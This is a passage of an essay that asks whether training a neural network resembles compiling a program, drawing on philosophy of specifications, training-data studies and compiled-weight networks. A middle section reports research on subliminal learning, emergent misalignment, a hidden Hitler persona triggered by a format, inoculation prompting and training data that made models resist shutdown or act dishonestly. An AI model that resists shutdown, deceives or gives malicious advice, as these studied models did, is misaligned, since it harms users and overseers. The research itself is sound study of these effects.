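Intentions also reach the network only through the data, the loss and the training script. Even a complete intention wouldn't be a text that training could translate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts intentions in a layer above the specification, and points out that checking a specification against them would require access to people's minds.

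A philosophically minded defender can reply that C is in the same position. In a book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved as if "+" meant quus, a function that matches addition for those numbers and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that this person meant addition all along, so that 68 + 57 is 125 and not 5. This is the same underdetermination as before, with quus in place of min(x, 10). Manganini extends the puzzle to software. A specification consists of symbols, and their meaning seems to depend on what the author meant by them. If the sceptic is right, there is no fact about which function a program implements, whether the program is a compiled binary or a neural network.

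Kripke answers that a community's agreement in using a word is enough for people to go on talking about its meaning. Manganini favours a similar answer for software, in which an artefact is correct when its users' requirements converge. C meets this standard very well, since programmers and compiler developers agreed that 1 is not greater than 255 before anyone found the version of GCC that got it wrong. No comparable agreement exists for the pump at x = 15. So the puzzle may be a problem for meaning in general, but it barely changes the gap between C and training data.

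Agreement can also arise after the fact. Manganini imagines traffic lights at a junction whose specification requires at least one of the two roads to have a red light at all times. A fault then keeps both lights red for a few extra seconds, and pedestrians start using the gap to cross. Eventually the designer may add the gap to the specification. People similarly come to rely on the quirks of networks. This gives them a standard for the next version, but training can't have translated a requirement that didn't yet exist.

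### Whether a trained network can be correct

Some philosophers conclude that trained networks can't be correct or incorrect. Their argument starts from developers' shift from coding to "curing", or preparing the data that a network learns from. If a self-driving car brakes too late for cyclists, its developers may have no faulty line of code to repair, so they add more recordings of cyclists and train the network again. The network's behavior depends much more on the recordings than on its algorithms, and nobody wrote those algorithms to meet a specification for driving.

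The argument then denies that a trained network implements anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three accounts of implementation:

- For William Rapaport, to implement something abstract is to interpret it in some medium, as a Python program interprets an algorithm.
- For Turner, implementation is the relation between a specification and the artefact under its jurisdiction.
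- For Giuseppe Primiero, an implementation is an instance of any higher layer.

All three require something at a higher level for the artefact to fulfil, and if functions come from people's intentions, training doesn't supply it. Developers can still ask whether a network is valid, much as scientists test a simulation against the world, but on this view they can't ask whether it is correct.

This is a convincing account of where networks come from, but the conclusion is too strong, because people sometimes have a specification that doesn't depend on training. One example is the rule for adding on a 59-hour clock. A network that gets every sum right is correct, however it came to do so, and any wrong answer is an error. Turner himself allows for a looser sense of implementation that only requires the artefact's states and steps to match the specification's.

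Validity fits better where there is no such rule. Buda and colleagues describe a face recognition system that labels a man with feminine features as a woman. In one sense the system works as intended, because its function is to sort faces by their typical traits, but it is also wrong about this man.

Manganini adds errors of justification, in which a network gives the right answer for a bad reason. One classifier distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Nobody objects to Clang's use of `lea` on such grounds, but the wolf classifier's method matters because it is the best available evidence of how the classifier will label a wolf on grass.

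### The model as a specification

Kästner keeps the idea of a specification but locates it elsewhere. Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the program is what people need. His example is a function that returns the date after a given one. If the specification was for the Gregorian calendar but the customer wanted the Hebrew one, the function can pass every test and still be useless to them.

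Before there is a specification, requirements engineers find out what the software should do by interviewing people and generalising from what they hear. Kästner compares training to this work because training also generalises from particular cases. He suggests that one could even regard the learned model as "a specification derived from data". The step that resembles coding comes afterwards, when standard software turns the model into a running service.

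When engineers convert a neural network to run on a different chip, the weights are the compiler's input rather than its output. They check the copy's answers against the original's, and if the two differ, they look for the fault in the copy. The original weights are therefore the standard for whether a copy is correct. But a cancer model only describes a patient's condition, so if it classifies a scan as clear and the patient has a tumour, the model needs correcting.

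Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and asks instead whether a model fits its purpose. Neither one wrong prediction nor high accuracy is enough to judge a cancer model. If one person in 2,000 has cancer, a model that always answers "no" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every case. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional tumour found, which can't be determined from the scans alone.

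If the model is treated as the specification, people have trouble judging whether the specification fits their needs, because a model is usually hard to interpret, as Kästner acknowledges. A customer can read a requirements document and reject it before anyone builds anything. The model also meets its own specification automatically, so there is no separate standard to check it against.

His advice about "bugs" also seems too sweeping. *Machine Learning with Requirements* argues that unintended behaviour violates requirements that people may know before collecting any data. For example, a cancer model shouldn't change its answer because the hospital's logo is in a different corner of the image. If it does, "bug" seems a fair word. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls for a single language for writing requirements on networks. Software would compile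 each requirement into either a check on the finished network or a training objective. At present, the version of a requirement used for checking can differ from the version used for training.

These requirements are real specifications, but they leave most of the behaviour open. The model that always answers "no" passes the logo requirement perfectly.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

Berry (2021), in *RE for AI*, recalls asking AI researchers how to write a requirements specification for determining whether an AI correctly implements its task. They shrugged. Kästner's explanation is that people use machine learning because they have no such specification, either because the problem is too complex or because nobody knows the rules.

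The usual example is the definition of a pedestrian. "A person on foot" leaves out someone in a wheelchair, a child in a pushchair and a man lying in the road. The argument is that programmers would have coded the definition if anyone could complete it, so wherever people use learning, there is no specification for training to translate.

This argument is flawed because people can state what a right answer is without knowing how to find one. It is easy to check that two numbers multiply to a third, but recovering the two from the third can be extremely hard. Similarly, developers who train a network to play Go have a complete specification of winning before they start, but not of how to play well. The argument is much stronger for pedestrians, and for much of what people want from language models, such as a tactful letter.

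Some cases are clear even without a definition. A woman walking across the road at noon is a pedestrian, and a network that misses her has made an error. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes to build on such agreement by extracting a widely accepted benchmark for concepts like "pedestrian", which engineers could use to find gaps in both the dataset and the network. That benchmark would have jurisdiction, in Turner's sense, over both, so the dataset wouldn't be the final authority.

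Defenders of the compiler analogy can also point out that much ordinary software began without a specification. Programmers used C for about seventeen years before it had an official standard, in 1989. Written specifications are also as prone to bugs as programs are, according to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whom Manganini quotes. People often adjust the specification and the program until the two match.

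This is a good reply to anyone who thinks networks are ungoverned simply because nobody specified them. But it doesn't show that training is like compiling, because a start-up that builds an app without a specification still writes source code. Its engineers can check whether the binary matches that code, even though customers may disagree about what the app should do. The nearest thing a trained network has to source code is its dataset.

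## Whether a training set can be read as source code

Someone who knows C can read `return x + y;` and predict what the function will return for numbers nobody has tried. If a dataset is source code, someone who knows machine learning should be able to read it and predict what a network trained on it will do.

Programmers sometimes misread code. Security holes survive years of review, and the Underhanded C Contest used to reward programs that looked innocent but weren't. But a reader who is unsure what a C program does can work through it using the rules of the language, without compiling it, and a second careful reader will reach the same answer. The question is whether readers of a dataset can do anything similar.

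Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether people can predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 requests and answers, that change a model's behaviour on some other subject. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets from a sample of 64 and guess which of eight behaviours each would produce, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Four failed an attention check, in which the behaviour appeared openly in the data. The other 21 were right 63% of the time.

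Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets produce several of the eight behaviours and Ye and colleagues accepted any that a dataset produced. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the participants scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the participants, with 86% on the first measure and 57% on the second. Much of its lead came from answering "resisting shutdown", which was right for two thirds of the datasets.

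The result shows that data can look harmless to an expert and still have a side effect, and that such data is easy to produce. Earlier work had found only dozens of examples. The result doesn't show that people can't predict what ordinary data will do. The search favoured datasets with unexpected effects, so this was a bit like testing programmers on entries to the Underhanded C Contest, and the participants spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

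### Number sequences that pass on a preference

The hardest datasets to read contain only numbers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up a preference from another model's number sequences, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
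2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

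van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 examples. For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher that had no special instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. The student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

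They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control sequences. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People's inability to read the lists doesn't settle the question, because few people can read the bytes `8d 04 37 c3` either, and a processor manual explains those. No manual explains the number lists, and researchers have had trouble finding which feature of them carries the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, most of the effect disappeared in GPT-4.1 nano, so the order seemed to matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discarded the order in smaller models by replacing every number with a random draw, weighted only by how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. This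 preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in models from the Pythia family, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A reader would therefore have to know which model the lists were for before knowing which features to examine.

The effect is also inconsistent. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral. In Qwen, numbers from teacher models with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made student models less likely to name those animals.

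### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In the other well-known case, anyone who knows Python can read the data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, for instance, and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets that went with it:

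| Dataset | Request | Answer | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | A coding task | Code with a security hole | Yes |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | Almost none |
| Educational | The same task, asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same code with a security hole | Almost none |

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same thing with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on incorrect advice about health, law and other subjects had similar effects, but training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't. Inside the misaligned models, they found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona".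 Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

A reader who predicted this result from the training set would be wrong about most models. The reader might reason that someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning is either careless or malicious, and that a malicious person might well recommend robbing a bank. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on the same kind of data. Only two, both very large, became misaligned in both runs. They also point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

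The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after 8 of 40 training steps but was not yet misaligned. More training on the same kind of examples then made it misaligned. A C programmer can also choose how long the compiler spends optimising, but this must not change what `add` returns.

Other datasets contain better clues to how a model trained on them will behave. Betley and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography (the favourite composer is Wagner, for example), mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format, and when the researchers used that format to ask the trained model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. In another experiment, a model trained on a list of outdated bird names answered as if it were living in the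 nineteenth century.

A person might well have guessed both outcomes by noticing the pattern in the data and asking what sort of speaker would give such answers. Nobody reads C this way, and a compiler that inferred a programmer's personality from 90 lines of code and added a 91st to match would be defective.

### Adding a purpose or an instruction

The educational dataset has the same answers as the insecure one, and only the requests differ. Because the request is part of the network's input, it is more like the condition in an `if` statement (write insecure code if someone asks for it) than like a comment. In C, a comment saying that a function is for teaching would have no effect on the binary.

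Dubiński and colleagues found that the condition doesn't work like an `if` statement either. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and confirmed that it answered ordinary questions normally. Then they wrapped the same questions in remarks about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, and 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The stated purpose had removed the effect from the standard test without removing it from the model. (GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, at 0.3%.)

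In a method called inoculation prompting, developers deliberately add an instruction during training that accounts for some unwanted behaviour in the data, then leave it out afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, seven of the ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was left out, but those seven almost always did so when it was included.

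Other results fit an `if` statement less well. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made models call themselves Hitler again at substantial rates. So did "When roleplaying, be funny!", though the rate ranged from zero to 90% across models that differed only in their random seeds. Similarly, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models inoculated against the effects of insecure code became misaligned again when told either "You write insecure code" or "You write secure code".

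A programmer who writes `if (p)` can count on the code being skipped when p is false. In these experiments, however, negating the instruction often still produced the same misaligned answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports this even for a word invented to mark the bad training examples. The models learned to respond more to the word itself than to its meaning in the sentence.

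*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the activations, or internal numbers, that a model computes while reading them. Prompts that brought the behaviour back tended to have activations like those for the training prompt, and this predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did. Working out which prompts will bring the behaviour back therefore requires the model as well as the dataset.

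### The base model as the language

A defender of the compiler analogy can argue that source code doesn't have a meaning by itself either. The expression `7 / 2` is 3 in C and 3.5 in current versions of Python. Perhaps a dataset likewise has a meaning only relative to the base model (the model before this round of training). Two base models that respond differently to insecure code would then be like two languages, or like two C compilers that differ on undefined behaviour.

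This is the best reply available. It would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences passed on a preference only when teacher and student shared a base model, since the numbers would be written in that model's language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations, and that training on the teacher's output leads the student to learn a similar vector. Researchers can test the vector on the base model before training the student. When it fails to produce a preference there, as with frogs and giraffes, the student doesn't acquire that preference either.

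The base model also helps to predict emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question was from the training data in the base model's activations. After training, questions closer to the data drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect match). Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that worked best. Both choices make the correlation look stronger, but the pattern held across many layers. They also found that rewriting bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

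If the base model is the language, it should be possible to use it to work out what a dataset means. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried this with datasets that pass on hidden preferences. A keyword search found nothing in them, and neither did GPT-4o when it read them. The researchers then ran each dataset through the base model, averaged the activations and added that average to the model's activations while it answered questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

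| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction but far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. The researchers also reported the best result over a range of settings, and the best setting would be hard to choose for a dataset whose effect nobody knew yet.

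All these methods require running the base model. Nobody has written down rules from which a person could derive the results. Some programming languages are a bit like this. Perl 5, for instance, has no official standard, and its interpreter determines what a program means. But Perl has extensive manuals, and its programmers can usually predict what their code will do.

If the base model defines what the training data means, its interpretation also can't be wrong. A model trained on car maintenance data that then recommends robbing a bank would have carried out its program correctly, which hardly anyone would accept.

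The data and the base model together don't determine the outcome. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In one setting, a student model whose teacher favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The effect also varied with the number of extra weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights of a smaller model. A full definition of the language would have to cover all these settings and the random seed.

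The "languages" aren't fully separate either. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass between different base models, though weakly. Among students that showed a stronger preference than every control student, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model. It was 6.0 points when their base models had the same starting weights but were trained on the pretraining text in different orders, and 0.8 points when the starting weights differed too.

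Ye and colleagues' datasets carry over much better. They chose every dataset for its effect on one small model, yet 72% had the same effect on all five other models tested. This suggests that much of a dataset's effect doesn't depend on the quirks of one network, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to read data. But the datasets that are hardest to read also carry over least often. Of those whose effect every automated reader missed, 53% carried over to all five models, compared with 84% of those the automated readers got right.

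Finally, the base model is itself a product of training. If it serves as the language for fine-tuning data, the pretraining text also needs a language, and the only model available at the start of pretraining was a set of random numbers.

### Predicting and tracing ordinary effects

Despite the surprising results of these experiments, the effects of training data are mostly predictable. Models trained on secure code or correct advice did not become malicious. Training on a task usually improves performance on that task. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), for example, a model trained directly on counting the letters in words reached 80.9% accuracy after two passes through the data. Researchers can also forecast some results before an expensive run. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts how the loss will fall during training and uses the results of smaller models to predict larger models'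 benchmark scores.

Forecasts of specific misbehaviour are improving too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a failure such as deception or flattery. The questions cover 17 models and 32 datasets. The best forecasting method did well above chance, but it wasn't accurate enough for developers to rely on when choosing training data.

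These forecasts are useful, but they are probabilities, based on how similar models behaved in the past or on measurements of the current one. A programmer, by contrast, can tell that `x - y` subtracts just by reading it.

Researchers can also work backwards from a trained network to the examples that shaped it. For the one-weight network y = wx, this is exact. With squared error, training approaches the weight

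w = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) / (x₁² + x₂²)

which is (2 + 8)/5 = 2 for the original two examples. Raising the second target by 1 adds 2/5 to w, so the mistyped 5 accounts for the whole change from 2 to 2.4. The same mistake in the first example would have added only 1/5.

Large networks have no such formula, but an approximation called an influence function plays a similar role. It estimates how much some quantity f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, would change if one example z counted slightly more in training:

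change in f ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ε is the extra importance given to the example, ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of its loss with respect to every weight, and ∇f is the slope of f. The matrix H describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H converts the slope of the example's loss into an estimate of how the trained weights would change. Grosse and colleagues applied a version of this method to large language models in 2023.

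A debugger does something comparable when it shows which line of source code an instruction came from. But an instruction usually comes from one or a few lines, while almost every training example has some influence on almost every weight. The calculation also requires the trained network, so people can use it to explain a behaviour they have noticed, but not to work out in advance what to look for.

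Tracing a behavior to its training data can still help developers fix it. Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset meant to teach Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. This resembles correcting a line of source code and recompiling, but a programmer can tell what the corrected line will do by reading it, while a developer who removes a dataset has to retrain the model and test it.

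## Networks whose weights are compiled or written instead of trained

Trained weights might lack a definite meaning because training is a poor way to give them one, or because a network's weights cannot hold an exact meaning at all. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by building networks without training, deriving every weight from a program.

Researchers were turning programs into neural networks long before large language models. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out how to build a network that performs the same operations as a given program. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues then wrote a compiler that turned an extended version of the language Pascal into networks. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) describes such networks as exact but impossible to improve by training. Each step of the program became a group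 of neurons with precisely set weights, and gradient descent would have changed those weights in ways that made the operations invalid.

Their own compiler produces a network that people can train further. It stores a program in tables of weights with one row for each line of code. One of their examples is a ten-line program that finds an item in a linked list, where each item records the location of the next. Its tables have ten rows, and a 1 in the fifth column of the first row of one table means that line 1 takes its first input from register 5.

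Bunel and colleagues then use gradient descent to make the program faster on the inputs it will receive. If the lists in the examples are always stored in order in memory, the network can learn to jump to the right place instead of following the list item by item. It may then give wrong answers for a list stored in any other order. Semantic preservation would rule out that change, but Bunel and colleagues require correctness only on the training distribution.

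### A three-line program inside a transformer

Language models are transformers, networks that alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do a calculation at each position separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language based on these two operations. A RASP program can do arithmetic and comparisons at each position. To combine information from different positions, it uses `select` to mark which positions each position should draw on and `aggregate` to average the values there.

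The compiler that Weiss and colleagues wrote works out how many layers a transformer would need for a program, but not its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote one that produces the weights as well. Their main example calculates, at each position in a string, what fraction of the characters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
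frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", it runs like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that `prevs` selects | 1st | 1st–2nd | 1st–3rd | 1st–4th |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out every value that each line of the program could produce, which is possible because the alphabet and the length of the input are limited. It then turns each operation into a block of weights, using a library of hand-made blocks, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the matrices. In the process, it translates the program into an intermediate language called Craft, which is analogous to assembly. In this example, the first line becomes an MLP layer and the other two together become an attention layer.

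The finished network has 14 labeled numbers at each position, whereas nobody can label the numbers in Llama's entry for "right". Twelve of the 14 encode the input (one, for instance, is 1 if the character is "a" and 0 otherwise), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

The network matches the program very closely but not perfectly. Attention gives every position a share above zero, because it computes the shares from scores using the exponential function, which is always positive. Tracr spaces the scores so that an unselected position gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the share of a selected one, which is negligible in practice.

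Lindner and colleagues also tried shrinking compiled networks with gradient descent. They trained a matrix to compress a sorting network's internal numbers into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original's intermediate results. The smaller network still sorted almost perfectly, but it recorded each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate number for each possible position. This change was a problem because Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools. A tool's explanation of a compiled network is easy to check against the program, but once the network was compressed, the program no longer described its internal workings.

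They expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. One reason is that RASP produces definite answers while a language model produces probabilities, though an extended version of RASP could fix that. A more basic reason, according to Weiss and colleagues, is that nobody could write the program in any language.

### Programs that training does not find

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to programs with loops. It has a compiler and an interpreter, which runs the program symbolically, without a network. The interpreter defines what the program should output, and the compiled transformer gives the same answers up to rounding. Researchers can therefore compare a network compiled from a program with one trained on the program's inputs and outputs.

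One of their tasks is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. They wrote two kinds of program for it. The sequential program moves along the string and flips a bit at each 1. The counting program adds up all the 1s at once, then uses a separate rule for each total to look up whether it is odd or even. The compiled networks were right every time. Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on strings of up to 20 symbols and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. The trained networks handled some longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than any training string had. The counting program behaves the same way without its rules for totals above 20.

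Shaw and colleagues turned this into a general test, which removes every rule and condition from a program that doesn't affect its answers on a training set. They prove that if anything can be removed, the compiled network has weights that could change freely without affecting any training prediction. The weight v in y = wx − v·max(x − 10, 0) was free in the same way. The test needs no training run, and for parity it correctly predicted how networks would generalise, even when the training data included the program's intermediate steps.

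The parity result also complicates the idea that training prefers simple functions. The trained networks behaved like the counting program, even though it has 31 rules after this pruning and the sequential program has 7. The counting program is simpler in that it needs fewer layers. To predict a network from a preference for simplicity, one therefore has to know which kind of simplicity training favours.

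Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, found a similar gap in networks that work on graphs (sets of points joined by lines). They trained networks to imitate standard algorithms. On graphs of the sizes used in training, accuracy was about 99% for all the algorithms. On larger graphs, it averaged 95% for breadth-first search, which explores a graph in all directions at once, but only 12% for depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. They also compiled some algorithms into weights and then trained those networks further. Depending on the order of the examples, gradient descent could move a compiled network away from the exact solution it started with.

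### A correctness theorem for neurons

*Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) proves the correctness of a compiler for Cajal, a deliberately tiny language whose only basic values are true and false. The compiler turns Cajal programs into linear neurons, which only multiply their input by a matrix. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that a compiler from ordinary data types to neural networks was correct.

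Even here it is possible to choose a translation that can't work. Suppose the compiler represents true as 2 and false as 5, and a function as a single number w to multiply by. The function that always returns true then needs 2w = 2 and 5w = 2, which no w satisfies. Cajal's compiler uses two numbers instead, (1, 0) for true and (0, 1) for false, and every function from one truth value to another becomes a two-by-two matrix:

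| Function | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Return the input | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Always return true | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The theorem is that a complete program evaluates to true exactly when its compiled neurons produce (1, 0), and to false exactly when they produce (0, 1). This is semantic preservation, in the same full sense for weights as for bytes. The proof is by induction, like the one for the stack machine.

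Cajal's correctness theorem stops holding when someone connects the compiled neurons to trained ones. Cajal compiles an `if` with condition (a, b) into a blend, a times the first branch plus b times the second. When the condition is true, (1, 0), the output is the first branch alone. The blend lets gradient descent adjust a trained network that supplies the condition. A hard switch would prevent this because the slope of the loss would be zero almost everywhere. But a trained network might output (1.3, 4.7), which is neither true nor false, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues conclude that for mixed networks the compiler should count as correct if the neurons learn the task well, and they turn to experiments.

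In one experiment, a network had to return a picture of a handwritten digit unchanged if it was a 1, and otherwise turn it into a 1. A network with a compiled `if` learned to do this, while an ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights produced the same 1 for every picture. When the first network failed on an oddly shaped 1, the researchers knew where to look, and found that the part supplying the condition had misclassified the digit. Adding a training penalty for mistakes at that point fixed the problem. The `if` had a meaning before training, but the network still had to learn from pictures what counts as a 1.

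### Weights written by a language model

RASP, ALTA and Cajal each require a programmer to learn a special language. In November 2026, researchers at MIT described language models that write the weights of other networks directly. Later that month, in *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) asked when people can prove that such a network is correct. They gave a language model a task in plain language and a fixed network architecture. The model wrote a short Python program that set every weight without training data or gradient descent.

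Nothing guarantees that the language model translates the task correctly, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues check each network it produces. (CompCert treats the choice of registers in much the same way.) They aim for a certificate, which is a checkable proof that one particular program or network meets its specification on a stated set of inputs. They obtained certificates of exactness for 12 of the 15 networks in their main collection, and each took about a minute of computing or less. These are some of them:

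| Task | Inputs the certificate covers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday of a date | Every date from 1600 to 2399 | Trying every input |
| Luhn checksum for card numbers | All 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits | Grouping the inputs into 145 cases |
| Checking a completed Sudoku | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Comparing the weights with a template that provably works |
| Finding whether the white king is in check | Every board with one white king, kings not adjacent and at most one piece per square | A solver, one proof for each square of the king |
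| Shortest path in a graph | Every graph with line lengths from 1 to 5, up to a distance of 4,096 | Induction |

The weekday network first needed a repair because the language model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day. Of the three networks without a certificate of exactness, one calculates US income tax and is provably within $1.90 of the right amount for incomes up to $2 million. The other two decode noisy signals and detect motion, tasks with no exact answer, and they perform about as well as the best possible methods.

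### How a finite check becomes a proof

Computers often run networks in float32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits and rounds whatever doesn't fit. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding another 1 gives 16,777,216, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, so a network could pass every possible test on one machine and fail on another.

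Bhattacharjee and colleagues rule this out with a simple condition. A neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, …, xₙ by weights w₁, …, wₙ and adds the results to a constant b, called the bias. Suppose all these numbers are whole, and let

M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|

If M is at most 2²⁴, every partial sum stays between −2²⁴ and 2²⁴, whatever the order of addition. Float32 can represent all of these sums exactly, so no rounding takes place. Weights such as 1/4 also work, since the sums can be counted in quarters. Suppose every neuron meets this condition on every input. Running the network once on all the inputs then proves that it is correct on any machine that does proper float32 arithmetic, if it gives the right output for each input. The proof doesn't cover the 16-bit formats that some systems use to save time.

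The Luhn checksum has too many inputs for that. It catches mistyped card numbers. To check a number, one doubles every other digit, starting with the first, and if a doubled digit comes to 10 or more, adds its two digits together. The number is valid if these results and the remaining digits add up to a multiple of 10. For example, in 5124, the 5 becomes 10 and then 1, the 2 becomes 4, and 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so the number is valid.

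The Luhn network has 160 inputs, ten for each of the 16 digits. A one-hot code represents each digit, with one of its ten inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0. The certifier goes through the digit positions one by one and keeps a list of the distinct totals that can reach the network's 192 hidden neurons, along with the correct remainder for each. This avoids trying all 10¹⁶ card numbers, which would take nearly four months at a billion per second.

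The list is short because of how the language model built the network. The weights replace each digit with its Luhn value, from 0 to 9, and the hidden neurons all work from the sum of those values. The rest of the network therefore gives the same output for any two card numbers with the same sum. Sixteen values from 0 to 9 can have any sum from 0 to 144, so there are 145 cases. The certifier runs the rest of the network on each case and checks that it outputs "valid" only for multiples of ten, which takes about a tenth of a second in total. The largest M is 289 in one layer and 44,405 in the other, so the result also holds in float32.

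The certifier works from the weights and doesn't assume that the network adds up Luhn values. If the language model had misplaced one weight, the list would have contained different totals, and the certifier would have detected any resulting wrong answer.

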